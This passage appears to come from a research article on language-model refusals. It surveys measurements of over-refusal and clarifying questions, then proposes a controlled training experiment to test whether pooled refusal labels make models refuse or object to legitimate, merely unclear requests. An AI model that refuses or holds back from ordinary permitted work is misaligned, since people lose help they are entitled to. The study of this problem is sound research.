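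The ten open-weight models responded to 850 requests under each prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to only 28 to 30, too few to rank them reliably. The analysis also counts a clarifying question as a non-refusal, so a model that responds to a harmful request by asking about its purpose is marked wrong.

Gupta and Tanwisuth addressed that problem in a second analysis that sorted responses into six types. Prompts that favoured clarification raised the share of responses labelled as clarification from 32% to 47%. Even the lower figure is far above the rates in *Knowing but Not Showing*. The gap may come from the different requests and prompts, or from labelling errors, since a human rater agreed with the automated labels on only 69% of 105 responses.

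Prompts can improve sensitivity when they tell a model what to check. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to look for unclear requests, missing tools and contradictory results before acting. With it, Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate on task pairs rose from 40% to 63%, its criterion fell from 0.85 to 0.24, and its sensitivity rose from 1.49 to 1.90. Claude Opus 4.7 started with almost no bias towards acting or holding back. The same instruction made it hold back too often, and its pass rate fell from 59% to 51% with hardly any change in sensitivity. The researchers wrote the instruction with the benchmark's categories in mind, so a developer who does not know which problems will occur may gain less.

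A developer can measure each kind of non-compliance separately by calculating a sensitivity and a criterion for each reason not to comply, comparing requests where the reason applies with contrast examples where it doesn't. If safety training lowers the criterion for questions about unknown facts but leaves sensitivity unchanged, the model has become more reluctant to answer without getting better at spotting what it doesn't know.

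### An experiment on pooled labels

None of these tests can show whether pooled labels cause spillover, because they measure finished models. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model on the same requests under two labelling schemes. Jain and colleagues came close with their refusal tokens, but they scored only whether the model refused. Itai and colleagues, who changed activations rather than training, write that they know of no earlier study that used one intervention method and matched pairs for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm.

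The experiment could start with a base model that has not yet learned to refuse. The training set would contain 1,000 requests for each of three reasons not to simply answer (a missing detail, missing knowledge or tools, and an objection to the request), along with contrast examples and ordinary requests. Writers would prepare four responses to every request, namely an answer, a clarifying question, an admission of a limit and an open objection.

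In supervised training, both copies of the model would learn identically worded, appropriate responses, and only the marker in front would differ. The pooled copy would see one marker for all three reasons, and the separate copy would see a different marker for each. The wording has to match because Kim and Kim found that changing it alone altered the rate of false refusals. Another pair of runs could use the same apology for all three reasons, to test whether shared wording matters more than a shared marker.

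For preference training, both copies would use the same four responses to each request but rank them differently. If the request lacks a detail, the pairs would be:

| Copy | Preferred and rejected responses |
|---|---|
| Pooled | Question over answer; admission over answer; objection over answer |
| Separate | Question over answer; question over admission; question over objection |

Each copy gets three pairs per request. The pooled copy learns that any way of holding back is better than answering, while the separate copy learns that asking a question is the only suitable response. For ordinary requests and contrast examples, both copies learn to prefer the answer to the other three responses.

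The pooled copy may object to unclear requests as soon as this stage ends, because some of its pairs reward exactly that. This would be a direct effect of the labels. To measure spillover, the researchers would then train each copy further in four separate runs. Three runs would each add 500 requests for a single reason, with their contrast examples, and the fourth would add the same number of ordinary requests. Let m_ij be how often a copy shows some behaviour on requests of type j after extra training on reason i, and m_0j the same rate after extra ordinary training. The spillover from i to j, and the part of it due to pooling, are

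$$S_{ij} = m_{ij} - m_{0j}, \qquad P_{ij} = S_{ij}^{\text{pooled}} - S_{ij}^{\text{separate}}$$

Suppose the pooled copy objects to 30% of unclear requests after extra safety training and 12% after ordinary training, while the separate copy objects to 14% and 11%. Spillover is then 18 points in the pooled copy and 3 points in the separate one, so pooling accounts for 15 of the 18 points. The researchers would calculate this for every pair of reasons in both directions, since safety training may affect clarification more than clarification training affects safety.

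Both copies need the same number of contrast examples. Jain and colleagues found that one contrast example per refusal stopped refusals from spreading, so an experiment with only that ratio might find no spillover in either copy. Running the experiment at two ratios, one contrast example per refusal and one per ten refusals, would show whether pooling matters only when contrast examples are scarce.

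A judge should see each request and the available tools but not the marker, and people should check a sample of the judge's labels. The matched prompts from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* could supply some of the test requests. Son and colleagues designed them as a controlled diagnostic set, so the test would also need real requests.

The results should show how responses to individual requests changed, because the net change in the refusal rate does not show which kinds of refusal increased or how many refusals became answers. Suresh and colleagues reported these changes for questions about images. In one of their comparisons, the refusal rate on 900 questions rose by 5.2 percentage points. Of all responses, 6.0% changed from an answer to a refusal citing insufficient evidence, 3.4% changed from an answer to a refusal without a clear reason, and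 4.2% changed from a refusal to an answer. None became a safety refusal.

With 1,000 test requests of each type, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. P_ij combines four such rates, so its standard error in a single set of runs is about 3.2 points, small enough to detect an effect of ten points or more. Repeating the runs with five random seeds would show how much the results vary between runs. The second stage has 160 runs, one for each combination of two copies, four kinds of further training, five seeds, two training methods and two contrast ratios.

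| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| More spillover in the pooled copy under both training methods | Pooling causes spillover |
| More spillover in the pooled copy under one method only | Pooling causes spillover under that method |
| Similar spillover in both copies | Pooling is not the main cause; similar requests or shared parameters are more likely |
| No spillover in either copy, although both learned the intended behaviours | Spillover does not occur with this model and this ratio of contrast examples |
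| One copy learned the intended behaviours much better than the other | The comparison is inconclusive |

DPO taught the intended refusals only weakly in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, so the inconclusive result is a real possibility for preference training. The researchers should decide in advance what counts as similar. For instance, they could require the 95% confidence interval for P_ij to lie entirely between −5 and 5 points. Without such a rule, a study too small to detect the effect could look like a refutation.
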